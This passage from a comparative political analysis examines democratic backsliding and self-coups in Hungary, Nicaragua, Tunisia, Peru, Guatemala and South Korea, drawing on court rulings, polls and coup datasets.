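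The limit on parliamentary service is much harder to defend. It bars 22 of Fidesz's 52 deputies from the next election but barely affects Tisza, because most of its deputies are new. It also has no obvious connection to restoring the courts. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the Venice Commission will consider its opinion on the president's removal at its session on 11 and 12 December.

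### How long do recoveries last?

Scheppele's later essay *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?* (2026) summarizes two studies of democratic recovery that seem to point in opposite directions. The first study examined 102 attempted recoveries between 1900 and 2023, and nearly 70 percent of those countries became democracies. The share was higher among countries that, like Hungary, were democracies before their decline and then suffered a full breakdown. Of those 39 countries, 33 became democracies again. The second study used the same data but followed countries for longer. Among democracies that had reversed a decline in the last thirty years, 90 percent began another within five years.

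The two findings are compatible, because a country can become a democracy again and then start to decline, and a new decline does not always lead to a new breakdown. The second study is probably the better guide for Hungary, because the first covers more than a century, and some of those recoveries may have happened under very different conditions. The 70 percent applies only to countries where a recovery had already begun. Democracy survived in less than a quarter of all episodes of backsliding from 1900 to 2019, according to research cited by Williamson and colleagues.

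Scheppele considers Poland, Brazil and the United States the closest parallels to Hungary and says all three are still moving back and forth between democracy and autocracy. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, is more optimistic about the government's first four months. He points out that it has far more to repair than the new governments of Poland, Senegal or Zambia had, but also far more power to do it, since it governs alone with a two-thirds majority. The same majority also makes a second decline easier if Tisza's intentions change.

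## Nicaragua, 2009 to 2021: electoral competition closed in stages

Daniel Ortega, like Orbán, spent years changing the rules in his favor, but before Nicaragua's 2021 election his government also jailed the people who might have beaten him. Ortega leads the Sandinista National Liberation Front (FSLN), the left-wing movement that overthrew the Somoza family's dictatorship in 1979. He was president from 1985 to 1990, lost an election and handed over power, and returned to office in January 2007. Over the next decade the FSLN took control of the courts, the legislature and the electoral council, and each gain made the next one easier.

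### From the re-election ruling to a legislature without rivals

The constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row or more than two in total, so Ortega could not run in 2011. He did not have the 56 votes in the National Assembly needed to lift the ban. According to LatinNews' *Ortega manoeuvres to lift ban on reelection*, he therefore turned to the courts, a route that had already worked in Costa Rica.

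The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Nicaragua* (2021) describes how quickly the case moved. On Thursday, 15 October 2009, Ortega and a group of mayors asked the Supreme Electoral Council not to apply the ban. The council refused the next day, because it had no authority to settle a conflict between articles of the constitution, and the group appealed to the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber that same day. Although the constitution allowed no appeal against the council's electoral decisions, the judges accepted this one by classing the refusal as administrative. On Monday they ruled that the ban violated the principle of equality and did not apply to Ortega or the mayors.

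Only judges loyal to Ortega took part in the ruling. Nobody had called the opposition judges to the session, according to reports cited in The Tico Times' *In Nicaragua, Sandinista magistrates accused of coup against constitution* (2009). The full court still had to confirm the ruling, which required nine votes. Later that week The Tico Times (2009) counted eight Sandinista judges and seven loyal to former president Arnoldo Alemán. In 2010 Ortega extended the terms of key judges by decree, although the constitution gave the Assembly the power to choose judges. That September the court upheld the ruling and applied it to everyone, not just the original plaintiffs. A former chief justice told The Tico Times that this was a "false ruling by an illegal court".

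Ortega won the 2011 election by 62 percent to 31, according to AFP's *Inter-American court condemns Nicaragua for Ortega's 2011 re-election* (2025). His opponent, Fabio Gadea Mantilla, challenged Ortega's re-election abroad and won his case more than thirteen years later. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Nicaragua is responsible for the violation of the political rights* (2025) calls the re-election rulings an "especially grave jurisdictional abuse" and finds that the electoral council favored the ruling party.

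The election also gave the FSLN the Assembly votes it had lacked in 2009. In January 2014 it amended the constitution to allow unlimited re-election, so Ortega no longer depended on a disputed court ruling. The amendment also abolished the runoff, which let a candidate win with any share of the vote if the opposition was divided.

In June 2016, five months before the next election, the Supreme Court gave control of the Independent Liberal Party, by then the main opposition party, to a rival faction. Many of the party's deputies rejected the new leader and lost their seats in July. The commission counts 29, while the figure is 28 in a news report it cites. Human Rights Watch's *Nicaragua* attributes the removals to the electoral council, which Ortega had filled with supporters. This left the best-organized opposition group without seats or a party to run under. Ortega won again that November,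 with his wife, Rosario Murillo, as vice president.

### The repression of 2018

In April 2018 the government raised social security contributions and deducted 5 percent from pensions. Pro-government groups attacked the first protests, and demonstrations spread across the country. Protesters blocked roads and demanded an end to Ortega's rule. From mid-June, police and armed government supporters cleared the barricades in raids known as "Operation Clean-Up". The last mass march took place on 23 September, and five days later the police declared public protests illegal.

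Counts of the dead differ because they cover different periods and rely on different records. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua* (2023) compares several:

| Source | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts appointed with the Inter-American Commission | 18 April to 30 May 2018 | 109 |
| Government of Nicaragua | 19 April to 13 September 2018 | 198 |
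| Center for Justice and International Law | 18 April to 1 October 2018 | 342 |
| Inter-American Commission | 18 April to 1 October 2018 | 350 |

All of the counts include police officers, about 22 in the longer ones. The government blames the protesters for the deaths and calls the protests an attempted coup. The UN experts examined 40 deaths in depth and concluded that all were extrajudicial killings. Thirty-nine of these victims died of gunshot wounds.

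The Inter-American Commission argues that the repression was possible because Ortega already controlled the courts and prosecutors. This argument is more convincing for the aftermath of the killings than for the killings themselves, which depended mainly on the police and armed groups. Prosecutors refused complaints about protesters' deaths, and judges allowed hundreds of arbitrary detentions. An amnesty in June 2019 ended the investigations. Unlike Erdoğan in 2016, Ortega never declared a state of emergency. With no independent court to object, he could suspend the right to protest through a police announcement.

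### Disqualification, arrest and an election

The legislature began preparing for the 2021 election in late 2020. In October it passed a law that required people and organizations with foreign funding to register as foreign agents and barred registered agents from running for office. In December it passed another that barred anyone considered a traitor, a term that covered people who called for sanctions or foreign interference. In May 2021 a new electoral law applied similar limits to parties. According to a report to the UN Human Rights Council, this undermined political debate, which international law should especially protect.

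On 2 June 2021 police raided the home of Cristiana Chamorro, one of the leading opposition contenders, and placed her under house arrest. By late July the authorities had detained seven people who hoped to run for president. Human Rights Watch reported that the accusations in the most prominent cases included inciting foreign interference. The electoral council also cancelled the legal status of three parties. The last, Citizens for Liberty, lost its status in August, which removed the only opposition candidate who had managed to register. On 7 November Ortega won a fourth consecutive term with about three quarters of the vote, according to official results.

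### Dating a step that took months

No single measure in 2021 was the decisive final step. Six of the other contenders were still free after Chamorro's arrest, and Citizens for Liberty could still run a candidate after the seventh arrest. The cancellation of that party was decisive only because earlier measures had closed every other opening. If the council had cancelled every opposition party in May, most of the arrests would have been unnecessary.

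The final step is more accurately dated to a period, from the end of May to mid-August 2021, than to a single day. At the end of May, Nicaraguans could still have had a presidential candidate who opposed Ortega and stood a chance of winning, but by mid-August they could not. The laws of 2020 are too early a date, because they gave the government grounds for disqualifying its opponents but did not yet remove any, and by the November election the contest was already over.

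Spreading the step over months also reduced the government's risk. A president who cancels an election outright risks losing everything if that one attempt fails. Ortega's government could arrest one contender, see whether protests followed, and release her if the reaction was too strong. The loss from any single failed attempt was therefore much smaller than L in the first section's calculation. Opponents also had no single event to unite against, whereas Venezuelans had Ruling 156. International bodies still recognized the pattern, and the Inter-American Commission condemned it in August as a coordinated set of measures, but the condemnation did not change the result.

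Holding the vote let the government claim a mandate. It also makes the case easy to miss for anyone who watches for a closed parliament or a suspended constitution. Juan Sebastián Chamorro, one of the jailed contenders, later gave a different test in an interview: "The moment opposition participation is not allowed, there are no elections" (quoted in Colón, 2026, *Nicaragua’s Latest Electoral Crackdown Leaves Region Looking for Answers*).

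### 2018 or 2021?

Colón reports that many see the repression around the 2021 election as the point of no return. The argument for placing it in 2018 is that little was left to stop Ortega after that year.

| Possible obstacle | April 2018 | Start of 2021 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, Assembly and electoral council | under FSLN control | under FSLN control | under FSLN control |
| Mass protest | possible | banned | banned |
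| Voters with a real opposition candidate | possible | possible if the government allowed it | impossible |

The FSLN had controlled all the state bodies since at least 2016, so only the other two rows help to choose between the dates. Protesters had no legal power to remove the president, but in the spring of 2018 they might have forced him to call an early election. After September 2018, nobody in the country could stop the government from jailing its rivals. The right to vote against the president is a weak check if he can withdraw it whenever he likes. On this view, the government already had the power it used in 2021.

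A ruler who can close an election does not always do so. Ortega allowed a contested vote in 1990 and lost it, and he could have made a similar miscalculation in 2021. The arrests suggest that his government took this danger seriously. Because it controlled the electoral council, it could perhaps have let the opposition run and falsified the count. But cheating a popular candidate of victory might have set off new protests, and the government evidently preferred to keep such a candidate off the ballot.

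By the definition used here, 2021 is the better date, because that is when voters, the last body that could lawfully remove Ortega, lost the power to do so. But 2018 matters more for judging when Nicaraguans could still have prevented the outcome. By the time the arrests began, more than 100,000 people had left the country and the opposition depended largely on the government's restraint.

### Did the pact of 1999 do the essential damage?

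Some accounts place the turning point in 1999, when Alemán, then president and head of the Constitutionalist Liberal Party, made a pact with Ortega to divide the top state posts between their parties and secure immunities. Antonia Urrejola, then president of the Inter-American Commission, traced the crisis back to this pact in a speech to the OAS (Urrejola 2021, *Intervención Presidenta Antonia Urrejola ante Consejo Permanente OEA*).

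Ortega benefited from the pact. A constitutional reform in 2000 lowered the share of the vote needed to win the presidency without a runoff from 45 percent to 40, or to 35 percent for a candidate at least five points ahead. In 2006 Ortega won with about 38 percent while two liberal parties split most of the opposing vote. Under the old rule he would have faced a runoff, which he might well have lost. The pact also gave the FSLN its large bloc of judges. A new electoral law allowed only parties to run and added grounds for cancelling their legal status. The law kept the indigenous organization YATAMA out of the 2000 local elections, and in 2008 the electoral council used it to cancel the legal status of a party of dissident Sandinistas.

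But the pact made two parties dominant, and Alemán's could still block the FSLN. In 2009 Ortega lacked the votes he needed in both the Assembly and the full Supreme Court. Alemán's judges could have blocked the re-election ruling by taking part in the case and voting together in the full court. Ortega had to act without them and extend judges' terms by decree, which the pact had not authorized. Alemán's role is closer to Brüning's in Germany, since he weakened the institutions without intending to give the other side complete control.

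The pact therefore explains how Ortega returned to power and why the courts were so partisan when he did. The sequence after 2009 better explains how he overcame the remaining opposition. Pro-government judges let him run in 2011, his victory let his party rewrite the constitution, and control of the court and council let it dismantle the main opposition party. This is some of the clearest evidence among the cases so far that captured institutions can prepare the way for a final step. The protests of 2018 help explain why Ortega took that step, since he could no longer count on winning an election against a free opponent.

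### Co-presidents and the end of regular elections

In February 2025 a constitutional reform made Murillo co-president and formally placed the legislature, courts and electoral council under the presidency. According to ISHR's *Nicaragua*, UN experts called this a "final blow" to the rule of law. It is hard to name a body that could have stopped Ortega before the reform but not after it, so the reform mostly wrote existing practice into law. It probably mattered more for the succession, because Ortega is in his eighties and Murillo would already hold the highest office if he died.

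On 19 July 2026, the anniversary of the revolution, Ortega announced that there would be no more elections. Within days the Assembly promised to carry out his plan (Janetsky, 2026, *Nicaragua’s parliament moves to abolish elections under Ortega’s order, fueling criticisms*). The government then retreated to a less explicit measure, an amendment that would exclude "traitors" and "coup plotters" from elections and lengthen presidential terms from six years to seven. The Assembly approved it unanimously on 1 September (Europa Press, 2026, *Nicaragua avanza en una reforma constitucional que impide a los "traidores" participar*). The next general election would move from November 2027 (Americas Quarterly, 2026, *REACTION*) to 2028. The heads of the army and police would also get seven-year terms, and Colón notes doubts about whether Murillo could keep control of both forces after Ortega's death.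 The amendment takes effect only if the Assembly approves it in a second vote, due in January 2027.

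## Tunisia, 2021: a parliament suspended and no court to rule on it

President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament on the evening of 25 July 2021, without first spending years capturing the courts and the election authorities as Ortega had in Nicaragua. Tunisians had overthrown the dictator Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in 2011, and their 2014 constitution divided power between an elected president, a parliament and a prime minister who needed parliament's confidence. A Constitutional Court was supposed to settle disputes among them, but when Saied suspended parliament, the court was almost six years overdue and had only one member.

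### The court on paper

The constitution, translated in Constitute Project's *Tunisia 2014* (2014), provided for a constitutional court of 12 judges with nine-year terms. The president, parliament and the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees judges' careers, would each appoint four. The court would rule within a week on disputes over the powers of the president and the prime minister. It could also remove a president for a grave violation of the constitution if two thirds of the deputies brought the charge and two thirds of the judges agreed. No other court could rule on whether a law was constitutional.

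The court had to be created within one year of the first parliamentary election. Democracy Reporting International's *Les effets de l’absence de la Cour constitutionnelle pendant la législature 2014-2019* (2019) puts the deadline at 25 October 2015, but parliament did not pass the law organizing the court until that December. Under this law, a candidate for one of the court seats filled by parliament needed the votes of two thirds of the deputies, or 145 of 217. The judicial council and the president could appoint their members only after parliament had done so, so a deadlock in parliament held up all the other seats.

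In the meantime, a provisional six-member body could review bills before the president signed them. It could not rule on emergencies, disputes between the president and the prime minister, or laws already in force.

### Why parliament filled only one seat

In 2017 the parliamentary groups announced four agreed candidates for the Constitutional Court. According to Inkyfada's *Without a Constitutional Court, "We Have No Defence Against Authoritarianism"* (2021), the secular party Nidaa Tounes withdrew its support at the last moment, and its Islamist coalition partner, Ennahda, probably did too. The following year only one of the four, the judge Raoudha Ouersighni, won enough votes. Parliament failed to fill the other three seats in eight voting sessions before its term ended in 2019. The next parliament held no vote on candidates before July 2021.

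Verfassungsblog's *Tunisia's Missing Court* (2025) describes an unintended deadlock, caused by rules that spread the appointments across three branches and required too much agreement. Mahdi Elleuch, a parliamentary observer interviewed by Inkyfada, blames the parties instead. He notes that in 2017 three members of the election commission easily won the same two-thirds vote, while the choice of its chair, which required only 109 votes, was deadlocked for a long time. In his view, Nidaa Tounes and Ennahda had enough votes to fill the court's seats but feared that it would one day rule against them, and the secret ballot let each party avoid blame.

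Elleuch's comparison shows that the threshold alone does not explain the failure. It is weaker evidence that the parties wanted no court at all, since Ennahda also tried to change the eligibility rules so that it could nominate its leader's nephew. More likely, each party wanted a friendly court but preferred an empty court to one that favored its rivals. If so, the high threshold did matter, because it let each party block its rivals' candidates.

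### Saied and the law of 2021

Saied, a constitutional law lecturer with no party, became president in October 2019. In January 2021 parliament approved 11 new ministers, but he refused to swear them in, citing alleged conflicts of interest. The prime minister, Hichem Mechichi, asked the provisional body for an opinion. It answered that only the Constitutional Court could settle the matter, according to the Carter Center (2021), an American organization that observes elections. The ministers could not take up their posts, so Saied was already benefiting from the court's absence months before he suspended parliament.

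In March parliament voted to lower the threshold for electing the court's judges to three fifths, or 131 votes. Saied refused to sign the bill because the deadline for creating the court had passed in 2015. By that reasoning Tunisia could never create the court, since changing the deadline required a constitutional amendment, and the court had to review every amendment.

He also had a political reason. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tunisian President Fears the Use of Constitutional Court to Overthrow Him* reports him saying that his opponents wanted "a court for settling scores". Removing him would have been difficult even with a full court, because it required the votes of eight of the 12 judges. If the four he appointed had stayed loyal, all the others would have had to vote against him. But the first stage, bringing a charge against him, was within reach. It required 145 votes in parliament, which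 had passed the bill again on 4 May by 141 votes to 15, as Tunisie Numérique (2021) reported.

The second vote overrode Saied's refusal, and the law professor Salsabil Klibi said that he had to sign by 8 May. Some deputies challenged the bill before the provisional body, which could not find the four votes it needed for a decision and sent the bill back in early June to Saied, who still did not sign it. The parties caused most of the delay, but Saied prolonged it in the last months before he suspended parliament. Even if he had signed, the court might not have been ready by July, since all three branches still had to make their appointments.

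### What Article 80 allowed

Article 80 let the president take "any measures" that exceptional circumstances required, but only when an imminent danger to the country's institutions, security or independence hampered the normal functioning of the state. The president first had to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament and inform the head of the Constitutional Court. The measures had to aim at a return to normal as soon as possible.

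Parliament was to remain in continuous session during the emergency. The president could not dissolve it, and deputies could not vote out the government. After thirty days, the speaker or any thirty deputies could ask the Constitutional Court to rule on whether the circumstances were still exceptional, and the court had fifteen days to answer. Without that court, the emergency could last as long as the president thought necessary.

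### From 25 July to a new constitution

On 25 July 2021, after months of political deadlock and during a severe wave of Covid-19, thousands of people protested in a dozen cities, and many wanted parliament dissolved. That evening Saied appeared on television with military officials beside him. He dismissed Mechichi, suspended parliament, lifted the deputies' immunity and put himself in charge of public prosecutions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Tunisia*, he argued that Article 80 only prohibited dissolving parliament, which implied that he could suspend it. That argument ignores the requirement that parliament remain in continuous session.

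Early the next morning, soldiers at the gate of parliament stopped the speaker, Ennahda's leader Rached Ghannouchi, from entering. His deputy, Samira Chaouachi, told them that the deputies had sworn to protect the constitution. According to Sawt Beirut, a soldier replied, "We vowed to protect the nation". Article 80 required Saied to consult both Ghannouchi and Mechichi. Ghannouchi called the suspension a coup, while Mechichi accepted his dismissal the same day.

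Saied's office had said the suspension would last thirty days, but parliament stayed closed. In late September he issued Decree 117, which suspended most of the constitution and let him rule by decree. More than 80 deputies called on their colleagues to gather outside the building on 1 October and demand its reopening, but police blocked access.

In February 2022 he dissolved the Supreme Judicial Council, and in June he dismissed 57 judges. On 25 July, exactly a year after the suspension, voters approved a new constitution that gave the president much more power. The official result was 94.6 percent in favor, but many of the largest parties boycotted the vote and turnout was 30.5 percent, so about 28 percent of registered voters voted yes. In the parliamentary election that December, turnout fell to 11 percent.

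### How popular was the suspension?

Grewal (2021), in *Executing Orders or Eroding Democracy?*, collected the early polls:

| Pollster | Dates in 2021 | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emrhod Consulting | 26–28 July | Saied's actions | 87% |
| Sigma Conseil | 4–13 August | Saied's actions | 94% |
| Zogby | 15 August–5 September | the actions of 25 July | 49% |
| Emrhod Consulting | 29 September–1 October | Decree 117 | 69% |

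Grewal, a political scientist who studies the Tunisian army, thinks the higher figures are probably inflated. People may have been afraid to criticize Saied, since military courts were prosecuting civilians who did, and the two Tunisian firms may have drawn biased samples. Public opinion can hardly have changed by 45 points in the two days between the second and third surveys, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. Even by the lowest figure, about half the country approved of closing an elected parliament.

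Parliament had done much to lose the public's trust. Grewal mentions fistfights in the chamber and a widespread belief, shared by the retired officers he interviewed, that politicians were corrupt. By contrast, an Afrobarometer survey cited in DW's *Tunisian crisis* (2021) found that 85 percent of Tunisians trusted the army, more than any other institution. Before the suspension, parliament's reputation had eroded much more than its legal powers.

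### The 2024 election and the conspiracy trial

Saied won a second term in October 2024 with about 90 percent of the vote, but fewer than three in ten registered voters took part. The Administrative Court had ordered the election commission to readmit three rival candidates, but the commission refused. Shortly before the vote, the new parliament took away the court's jurisdiction over election disputes. By then, Tunisians had hardly any lawful way to replace the president.

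The authorities also prosecuted many of his opponents. In the largest case, an appeals court in November 2025 convicted 34 opposition leaders, lawyers and businessmen of conspiracy against state security and sentenced them to up to 45 years. On 3 September 2026 Tunisia's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, rejected their final appeals. allAfrica's *Tunisia Court Upholds Long Sentences in Mass Trial of Opposition Figures* (2026) lists 20-year terms for four prominent politicians, including Issam Chebbi and Jawhar Ben Mbarek. Nejib Chebbi, who leads the main opposition alliance, received 12 years. Associated Press' *Tunisia’s top court upholds opposition convictions in a state security case* (2026) describes the case as part of a wider crackdown on activists, journalists and lawyers since 2021.

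### Would a court have stopped Saied?

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that a constitutional court could have restricted Saied's broad reading of Article 80. Under that article, however, deputies could not have asked for a ruling until 24 August, and the judges would have had until 8 September to give one, more than six weeks after parliament was suspended. The court would have ruled only on whether the circumstances were still exceptional, and during a pandemic and an economic crisis it might have decided that they were.

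Disputes over the powers of the president and the prime minister had a faster route, but it depended on the prime minister, Mechichi, who gave up within a day. Charging the president required the votes of 145 deputies, but soldiers were keeping deputies out of the chamber.

Saied might have ignored the judges if they had ruled against him in early September. He had already refused to sign a law that parliament had passed over his objection, and in 2024 the election commission disregarded the Administrative Court without serious consequences. Much of the public would also have sided with him against judges whom an unpopular parliament had helped choose.

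The army's reaction to a ruling is harder to predict. A general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would itself have been an intervention in politics. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal (2024) therefore recommends giving armies a way to refer doubtful orders to judges. A ruling could have let the generals withdraw from the gate without appearing to take sides. But Bou Nassif (2022) argues in *Coup in Tunisia* that they had their own reasons to support Saied, because they wanted a strong leader who would help them keep the influence and resources they had gained since 2011. If he is right, a ruling would have changed much less.

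A sitting court would therefore probably not have prevented the events of 25 July. It would have had a better chance of stopping Decree 117 two months later, when Saied could no longer present his measures as a brief emergency. It might have helped most before July, by settling the dispute over the ministers in a week. That would have removed one cause of the deadlock that made so many Tunisians welcome the suspension.

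### Erosion by omission

In Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary and Nicaragua, rulers took over or weakened existing checks. In Tunisia, parties that later opposed Saied never set up an important one, the court that could have ruled on his actions, and he took advantage of its absence. In the calculation from the first section, a missing court raises a ruler's chance of success just as a captured one does, since neither will block him. The ruler also avoids the effort and publicity of capturing it. Human rights groups had warned about the missing court for years, but opponents never had a purge or a court-packing law to rally against.

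After a seizure of power, however, a court with no judges is less useful to a ruler than a loyal one. Venezuela's judges voided the legislature's acts, approved the budget and gave Maduro a legal argument for each step. No Tunisian judge had the authority to confirm Saied's reading of Article 80, so he had to rely on soldiers, his own popularity and later a referendum.

Tunisia best fits the third reading set out at the start, in which erosion and the final step share a cause. Quarrels among the parties left the court empty and also discredited parliament, whose poor reputation gave Saied much of his support. Nobody seems to have left the seats vacant to prepare for a seizure of power. The vacancies still had a smaller effect of their own, because they made the seizure somewhat easier.

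Tunisia still has no constitutional court, and party deadlock no longer explains why. Under the 2022 constitution, the president appoints the court's nine members by order from among the most senior judges, without a vote in parliament. By September 2025 Saied had appointed none of them. In February 2026 a parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on a bill to organize the court, according to Tunisie Numérique's *Tunisia* (2026).

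## Peru, Guatemala and South Korea: seizures attempted without long erosion

Saied benefited because Tunisia's parties had never filled the constitutional court. In Peru, Guatemala and South Korea, four presidents tried to take full control while the courts and opposition-led legislatures were still working. Each had been in office for less than three years. If erosion prepares the way for a final step, attempts like these should usually fail, and three of the four did.

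| President | Date of the attempt | Months in office | The army | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberto Fujimori, Peru | 5 April 1992 | 20 | supported him | he ruled until 2000 |
| Jorge Serrano, Guatemala | 25 May 1993 | 28 | went along for a week | he lost office on 1 June |
| Pedro Castillo, Peru | 7 December 2022 | 16 | refused | Congress removed him the same day |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea | 3 December 2024 | 31 | sent troops, some of whom stalled | he gave up after six hours |

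### Fujimori and Serrano

Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and a war against the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. His party held less than a quarter of the seats in each chamber of Congress, and Congress resisted his use of decrees. On the night of 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts, and soldiers occupied their buildings. Members of Congress met elsewhere and swore in his vice president as president, but the army, whose commander Fujimori had appointed a few months earlier, ignored them.

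Most Peruvians blamed Congress and the judges for the country's troubles, and polls soon put Fujimori's approval at around 80 percent. In November a group of officers led by a retired general planned a coup to restore democracy, but the government discovered the plot and arrested them. Under foreign pressure Fujimori held elections for a new congress, which wrote a new constitution. Zhu (2024) argues in *Leadership Transitions and Survival* that his ultimate aim was to stay in office, since the 1993 constitution let him run again in 1995. He later relied heavily on bribery to keep control.

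Serrano tried to copy Fujimori a year later. He suspended parts of the constitution and dissolved Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. The Constitutional Court's judges met anyway and declared his decree void the same day. The electoral tribunal refused to organize the elections he wanted, business leaders and unions joined the opposition, and the United States cut aid and threatened Guatemala's trade preferences. In a second ruling on 31 May, the court told the ministries of defense and the interior to help enforce the first. The next day the army, which had tolerated the takeover until then, forced Serrano out. Congress then chose the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, as president.

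The army took a week to act on the court's first ruling, so the ruling was not enough by itself. Sanctions and the loss of business support probably did more to change the officers' minds. But the rulings gave them a lawful way to abandon Serrano without taking power themselves. Generals in Tunisia in 2021 and Peru in 1992 had no such ruling, though the Peruvian generals had little desire for one.

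### Castillo's two hours

Congress was due to vote on the afternoon of 7 December 2022 on removing Castillo, its third attempt to do so. Shortly before noon he announced that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew, reorganizing the courts and ruling by decree until a new legislature could meet. The constitution allowed a president to dissolve Congress only after it had refused confidence in two cabinets, and this Congress had not done so.

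Several ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police issued a joint statement refusing to support Castillo. Congress brought its vote forward and removed him within about two hours of the speech, with 101 of 130 votes. Police arrested him as he tried to reach the Mexican embassy. Before the speech, his opponents may well have lacked the 87 votes they needed, so the attempt probably united them.

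Castillo announced almost the same measures in Peru as Fujimori had. Peruvians disliked Congress in 2022 too, even more than they disliked Castillo, so an unpopular legislature was not enough for his attempt to succeed. The clearest differences were that Fujimori was popular and had the army's support.

### Six hours in Seoul

Yoon, a conservative former prosecutor general, won the 2022 election by less than one percentage point. The liberal opposition controlled the National Assembly and won another large victory in April 2024. It impeached senior officials and threatened to cut the budget, while Yoon vetoed its bills. When he declared martial law, South Korea's first in 45 years, he said he had to eradicate "anti-state forces" behind the opposition (Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*).

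| Time, 3–4 December 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| about 10:50 p.m. | Police begin to close the gates of the National Assembly |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| about 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters land special forces in the Assembly's grounds |
| about 12:30 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
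| about 12:50 a.m. | The speaker opens the session |
| 1:01 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift it, and the cabinet agrees minutes later |

The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demands it, so at least 151 had to reach the chamber. Some climbed the perimeter fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey and called on citizens to defend the building. Many came and blocked the soldiers, while staff inside barricaded the doors.

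In Asia Times, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright report that 18 of the 190 votes came from Yoon's own party. The opposition's 172 votes would have been enough to pass the motion, but it would have failed if the troops had kept out 40 of the members who voted for it.

GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, attributes the lawmakers' success partly to a delay in moving the troops. Some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, but many complied and easily took over the offices of the National Election Commission. GIGA concludes that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The Assembly was an effective check that night only because its members reached the chamber before the soldiers did.

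### Yoon's removal and trials

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, after a first motion had failed because his party boycotted it. His removal then required the votes of six Constitutional Court judges. Three of the court's nine seats were vacant, so a single judge could have kept him in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint the three nominees the Assembly had approved. The Assembly impeached him too, and Han's replacement appointed two of them. South Korea had come close to Tunisia's problem of a court with too few judges.

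In January 2025 investigators needed two attempts to arrest Yoon because hundreds of presidential guards protected his residence. On 4 April all eight judges voted to remove him. They found that he had no legal grounds for martial law, had not followed the required procedures and had disregarded the Assembly's right to demand its end.

ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) covers the main criminal case, in which a court found that Yoon had sent troops and police to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and rule unchecked for a "considerable time". His lawyers say he only wanted to alert the public to the opposition's obstruction. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) gives the date of the next decision. Kim's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) covers the first case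 to reach the Supreme Court, and The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) covers his first final acquittal.

| Charge | Latest result | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | life in prison, February 2026 | both sides have appealed, and prosecutors want the death penalty |
| Bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | seven years | final since 9 July 2026 |
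| Sending drones into North Korea | 23 years, reduced from 30 | appeals court ruling of 4 December 2026 |
| Perjury | acquittal | final since 26 November 2026 |

According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the appeals court found that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke it and create the conditions for martial law. Unlike Erdoğan, who had a real emergency after the failed coup of 2016, Yoon tried to manufacture one. North Korea did not retaliate by force, but he declared martial law anyway.

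### Had Yoon already weakened the checks?

According to GIGA's analysis, South Korea's martial law was the culmination of years of backsliding, not a seizure without prior erosion. Yoon used prosecutors against political opponents and critical media. He also gave former schoolmates key posts in the army, the police and the intelligence service, and reversed his predecessor's security-sector reforms. The plans for martial law went back to at least March 2024.

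These steps helped Yoon start the operation, because loyal commanders were willing to send their units. But they did not weaken the two bodies that defeated him: the Assembly, where the opposition had a large majority, and the Constitutional Court, which could still remove him. They look more like coup-proofing than like the erosion stage in Hungary or Venezuela. His attempt is therefore a fair comparison case for the capture of courts and legislatures, but a poor one for the capture of security forces.

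Fujimori, too, had chosen his army commander before he acted. Neither president needed years to do this, because both could make such appointments without a hostile legislature's approval.

### How many self-coups succeed?

Scholars have counted these seizures in several ways. Chin and Wright count illegal acts by elected leaders against other parts of the state, including attempts to overturn an election. Their figures build on the Colpus dataset of coups, which Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, looks for rapid moves by a sitting leader to keep or extend power illegitimately. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use a much broader category that includes gradual steps and covers both democracies and dictatorships. Zhu counts only cases in which leaders try to stay beyond their original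 term.

| Dataset | What it counts | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright | self-coup attempts by elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Goldsmith | self-coups | 1950–2022 | 147, plus 90 borderline cases |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | events that significantly reduce the limits on a leader's power | 1918–2019 | 495, by 279 leaders |
| Zhu | extensions of a leader's term by extra-constitutional means | 1945–2023 | 83 |

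Chin and Wright find that more than four out of five self-coup attempts succeeded, a much higher rate than for ordinary coups. Zhu finds a similar rate of 64 out of 83, or 77 percent. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied 234 presidents since 2000 and found a higher failure rate, with about one third of those who tried to overstay failing.

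Baturo and Tolstrup's data are less suitable for calculating a success rate, because their definition, read literally, requires a reduction in the limits on a leader, which excludes failed attempts. The Cline Center's dataset merges several older coup lists, including Powell and Thyne's, and includes self-coups as one type among many. Its overall success rate therefore mostly describes attempts to unseat a leader.

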